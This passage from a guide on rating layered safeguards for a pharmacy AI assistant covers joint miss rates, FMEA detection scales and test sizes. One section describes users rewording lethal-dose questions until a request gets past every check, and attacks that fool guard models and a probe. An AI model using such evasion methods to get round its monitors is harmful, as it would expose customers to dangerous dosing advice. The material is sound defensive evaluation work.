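The test should reproduce daily use as closely as possible, with the same retrieved leaflets, thresholds and time limits. The pharmacist should receive only the faulty drafts that passed both automated checks, mixed with correct drafts and carrying the usual "passed" mark. Testing each safeguard separately is a poor substitute, since the assembled stacks in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* let through more harmful requests than separate tests had suggested.

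Even small differences between a test and daily use are worth checking. Yang sent most cases to the model judges in batches of ten, although a real agent would propose one action at a time. Yang therefore had three of the judges reassess 100 cases one by one and found their verdicts stable.

The automated checks should also record a verdict on drafts that an earlier check has already stopped. This costs little and helps show what each control adds:

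- Without the pharmacist, 60 wrong answers would reach customers instead of 24. The pharmacist therefore adds 36 catches.
- Without the filter, 100 wrong answers would reach the pharmacist instead of 60. The pharmacist would probably catch some of the extra 40, so the filter adds at most 40 catches.
- Without the grounding check, 200 wrong answers would reach the pharmacist instead of 60, so the grounding check adds at most 140 catches.

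These figures assume that the pharmacist would read just as carefully with one check missing. The chain can replace "at most" with an exact number by also giving the pharmacist the extra drafts. Either way, the filter adds far fewer catches than the 800 in its solo test, which the chain should know before it pays to renew the filter.

### Converting the count into a rating

The 24 leaks come from one set of 1,000 wrong answers, but the rating has to apply to the assistant's future wrong answers. Another 1,000 with the same causes might produce 18 leaks, or 30. The 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate runs from about 1.5% to 3.6%. The team should base the rating on the upper end, about 36 leaks per 1,000.

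The following scale is illustrative and doesn't come from any standard:

| Detection rating | Share of failures that pass every check |
|---|---|
| 1 | None, because passing is impossible |
| 2 | 0.05% or less |
| 3 | Over 0.05%, up to 0.15% |
| 4 | Over 0.15%, up to 0.5% |
| 5 | Over 0.5%, up to 1.5% |
| 6 | Over 1.5%, up to 5% |
| 7 | Over 5%, up to 15% |
| 8 | Over 15%, up to 50% |
| 9 | Over 50%, but not all |
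| 10 | All, or no control exists |

Each boundary is about three times the one before it, so a stack that misses one failure in ten gets a different rating from one that misses one in a thousand.

The next table applies this scale to the pharmacy's row. Severity is 9, and the last two columns show the action priority for occurrence ratings of 3 and 4:

| Method | Leaks per 1,000 | Detection rating | Priority at occurrence 3 | Priority at occurrence 4 |
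|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best control | 100 | 7 | High | High |
| Counting failures that pass every check | 24 (upper limit 36) | 6 | Medium | High |
| Product rule | 2 | 4 | Low | High |
| Product rule, with refusal training counted again | 0.5 | 2 | Low | High |

At an occurrence rating of 3, the best-control rule would require the team to act or justify not acting, while either version of the product rule would let the team take no action. According to Omnex's *Understanding AIAG-VDA System/Design FMEA* (2019), a team that takes no action on a low-priority row must at least enter "No Further Action is Needed". If the team took no action here, it would enter those words for a failure that gives 24 customers a year a potentially fatal dose.

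Counting refusal training twice makes the estimate four times too low, but it doesn't change the label here because the product rule has already brought the row's rating down to "low".

The choice of method doesn't change the label at an occurrence rating of 4, so a team with limited time should first run joint tests for severe failures rated 2 or 3 for occurrence, where the label depends most on detection.

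Barsalou's condensed priority table and Omnex's version agree on all the labels for severities of 9 and 10, but not for severities of 7 and 8. With an occurrence rating of 3 and a detection rating of 7, for example, Barsalou's table gives medium and Omnex's gives high. The June 2020 corrections, as reproduced by the Japanese Standards Association, don't explain the difference, because they leave the priority table for design and process FMEA unchanged. AIAG also says the corrections don't change the method. For a failure with a severity of 7 or 8, a team should look up the label in the handbook rather than in a summary.

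### Splitting the row by cause

The single rating of 6 conceals a large difference between the causes:

| Cause | Wrong answers | Leaks | Upper limit | Detection rating | Priority at occurrence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated leaflet | 100 | 23 | 32% | 8 | High |
| Other causes | 900 | 1 | 0.6% | 5 | Medium |
| All | 1,000 | 24 | 3.6% | 6 | Medium |

Almost a quarter of the wrong answers from outdated leaflets reach customers, compared with about one in a thousand of the other wrong answers. If the team keeps one row, it sees a medium priority and might spend its money on a filter that is slightly better at everything. Splitting the row in two shows the team that it needs to deal with the outdated leaflets. Replacing them promptly would prevent most of those 100 wrong answers, including most of the 23 that reach customers.

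The outdated-leaflet row has a tenth of the original cases, so its occurrence rating might fall from 3 to 2. That wouldn't change the label, because the priority table treats 2 and 3 alike at this severity. An occurrence rating of 1 would make the label low, but Omnex's table reserves that rating for causes that the design has made impossible, and this cause still produces 100 wrong answers a year.

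The average miss rate of Yang's set of rules hid a similar weak point. The rules missed 13.4% of dangerous actions overall, but more than half of those in one collection.

Splitting a row leaves fewer failures to support each new rating. If the team divided the 1,000 wrong answers into twenty rows of 50, a row with no leaks would still have an upper limit of about 7%, which gives a rating of 7 and a high priority. The team should therefore split a row only if the causes are likely to leak at different rates or need different remedies.

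### How many failures a good rating needs

A test with no leaks doesn't show that the joint miss rate is zero. If the true rate were 0.2%, the chance of seeing no leaks among *n* failures would be 0.998ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% at about 1,500 failures, so a team needs that many without a leak to claim a joint miss rate of 0.2% or less with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the rate the team wants to claim gives roughly the number of failures needed at that confidence level.

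Even one or two leaks make the test considerably larger:

| Claim | Failures needed with no leaks | With one leak | With two leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or less (rating of 6 or better) | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 0.5% or less (rating of 4 or better) | 600 | 950 | 1,260 |
| 0.2% or less | 1,500 | 2,370 | 3,150 |
| 0.05% or less (rating of 2) | 6,000 | 9,490 | 12,590 |

The assistant writes about 1,000 wrong answers of this kind a year. To justify the product rule's estimate of 0.2%, someone would have to collect every one of them for a year and a half and find that none got past the chain. Justifying the rating of 2 would take six years, and the safeguards couldn't change during that time. Multiplying the three safeguards' separate miss rates takes a minute and appears to give the same assurance.

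Rewording existing failures doesn't get around this. If the chain wrote ten versions of each of 150 wrong answers, it would have 1,500 drafts, but all ten versions of an answer might pass or fail together. The team could then learn little more from testing the 1,500 drafts than from testing the original 150 answers.

The table uses a one-sided limit, which has a 5% chance of being too low. The pharmacy's limit of 36 is the upper end of a two-sided interval and has a 2.5% chance of being too low. By that stricter standard, supporting the claim of 0.2% would take about 1,840 failures. The pharmacy's rating is 6 under either convention, but the team should choose one in advance and write it beside the scale.

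Yang treats tests without leaks similarly. In one of the three collections, each pairing of the rules with a judge caught all 129 dangerous actions, so Yang reported a limit for these pairs rather than an estimate. By the one-sided method, their true joint miss rate could be as high as 2.3%. That rates a 6 on the illustrative scale, the same as the pharmacy's stack with its 24 leaks.

A small test can also make a rating worse. If the chain tested only 250 wrong answers and 6 got through, the joint miss rate would again be 2.4%. But the upper limit would be about 5.2%, which would raise the detection rating to 7 and the priority to high. The team could improve the stack or test more failures, and testing might well be cheaper.

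### When nobody has tested the checks together

A team that has only solo miss rates can use the best-control rule, or it can multiply the rates after raising them to allow for dependence. This table does the second with the degrees of dependence from THERP, the nuclear industry's method for human error. It leaves the filter's miss rate at 20% and raises the other two:

| Assumption | Calculation | Leaks per 1,000 | Detection rating | Priority at occurrence 3 |
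|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.10 | 2 | 4 | Low |
| Low dependence | 0.20 × 0.145 × 0.145 | 4 | 4 | Low |
| Moderate dependence | 0.20 × 0.229 × 0.229 | 10 | 5 | Medium |
| High dependence | 0.20 × 0.55 × 0.55 | 61 | 7 | High |
| Best control | 0.10 | 100 | 7 | High |

The true count of 24 is between the results for moderate and high dependence. But without a joint test the team wouldn't know that, and the team's assumption about dependence would alone determine whether the priority was low, medium or high. The beta factor has the same weakness.

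The result depends on the order of the calculation. If the team starts with the grounding check and treats the filter as the second control, high dependence gives 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.55, or 33 leaks instead of 61. The rating falls from 7 to 6 and the priority from high to medium, although the three controls and the wrong answers are the same.

The best-control rule is the better default for a severe failure because the team doesn't have to guess how dependent the safeguards are. A product with stated dependence is more useful for showing how much the rating relies on that guess. The team can use the priority with some confidence if it stays the same from low to high dependence, but needs a joint test if it changes, as it does here.

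As a compromise, the team can run just the filter and the grounding check together on the 1,000 wrong answers, which takes only computer time. Of those answers, 60 get past both. The team can then assume high dependence for the pharmacist alone, which gives 60 × 0.55 = 33 leaks. This is much closer to the true count than any row in the table because the team has replaced one of its two guesses with a measurement.

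### The handbook has no such scale

A reasonable objection is that the AIAG-VDA handbook grades controls by type and doesn't convert miss rates into detection ratings. A 6 based on the pharmacy's count therefore isn't equivalent to a 6 in the handbook, and the priority table wasn't designed for it.

The method leaves room for adaptation. Rowzee writes that organisations may use the handbook's priority table or their own criteria to decide which rows need action. Omnex accepts modified rating tables if the company also reviews the priority table, and wants the final FMEA report to include a copy of the modified tables. Readers can then see that the scale isn't the handbook's.

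The handbook doesn't rule out numbers. Its supplement for monitoring refers teams to ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics, for how to determine the effectiveness of diagnostic monitoring. The original edition also included an alternative occurrence table with predicted failure values, but the corrections reproduced by the Japanese Standards Association removed it. Neither gives the scale in this section official standing.

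Reviewing the priority table means working out how many failures could get through under each label. With the illustrative scale, a severity of 9 and an occurrence rating of 3, the priority is low as long as no more than 0.5% of failures get through. For the pharmacy, that allows up to 5 customers a year with a potentially fatal dose, without requiring the chain to act. If the chain finds this unacceptable, it should move the boundary before the test, because moving it afterwards can produce almost any label. For instance, if ratings of 7 began at 3% instead of 5%, the pharmacy's upper limit of 3.6% would give a high priority.

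If a customer insists on the handbook's tables, the supplier can enter the official rating and record the count beside it. An entry such as "24 of 1,000 passed every check, upper limit 36" gives a reader more information than either rating.

### Rare failures and deliberate attacks

A test set can't contain everything that will go wrong, but leaving out a rare failure lowers the estimated joint miss rate only slightly. Suppose that one wrong answer in 1,000 has some unusual cause that gets it past every check. A random sample of 1,000 wrong answers has a 37% chance of containing none of these. Their absence would lower the estimate by only 0.1 percentage points.

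A rare failure may become common or have a much worse effect than the others. Wrong doses for children might make up a tiny share of the test set but become common in use once the chain starts advertising the assistant to parents. The team should give any such failure it can foresee a separate row and write test cases for it. The count won't reveal the danger from failures the team can't foresee.

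Deliberate attacks are a more serious problem, because someone who wants to know a lethal dose can keep rewording the question. Suppose each version has a 2.4% chance of getting past every check. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds would be:

1 − 0.976⁵⁰ ≈ 0.70

A stack that stops more than 97% of individual attempts could therefore fail against most people who kept trying.

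*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* shows how much such results can depend on the attack. With no safeguards, one automated attack got harmful answers to 74% of requests, and a guard model cut this to 3%. A different attack with a thirtieth of the search budget succeeded 19% of the time against the same guard model. On the illustrative scale, the 3% and 19% results would give ratings of 6 and 8.

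The same paper describes a probe that scored 0.93 at telling ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet it blocked none of the attack prompts, because the attack had shifted the probe's scores into the range for harmless requests.

The pharmacy's row for lethal doses therefore needs a different count. The chain could give skilled testers a fixed number of attempts at each request and record the share of requests where at least one attempt succeeds. The result would apply only to attackers with similar skill and patience, so the row should include the number of attempts allowed. Without such a test, 10 is the safest rating.

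### Repeating the test

Omnex tells teams to update an FMEA when they plan to modify a component or use it in a new environment or application. For a generative AI product, these changes include a new model version, a reworded policy or a new set of documents.

Only some of these changes require new failures. If the chain changes the filter's threshold or the grounding check's model, it can run the new version on the 1,000 wrong answers it has saved. If it replaces the model that writes the answers, the new model will make different mistakes, so the saved answers will no longer represent the errors the checks need to catch. The chain then has to collect failures again. Until it has enough, it should go back to the best-control rule, with solo miss rates measured on whatever failures it has.

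An unannounced model change can also distort a comparison between causes. In Yang's test, the unrequested version of one judge appeared mostly in one of the three collections, so the version could have caused a difference between collections. If the model behind the pharmacy's grounding check changed halfway through the test, just before the answers from outdated leaflets were checked, the new version might have caused some of the leaks in that row. Recording the model version with every verdict would reveal the change.

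The chain should keep part of its test set away from the people who develop the checks. If they fix each leak they find, the stack will do better on those answers than on new ones, and a repeat test will give too good a rating.

When the chain adds a safeguard, it can provisionally enter the rating it expects. Omnex describes the new ratings after such an action as predictions, and keeps the action's status at "implementation pending" until someone has verified that the action works. Verifying a new check in a stack means running all the checks together again and counting the failures that still get through.
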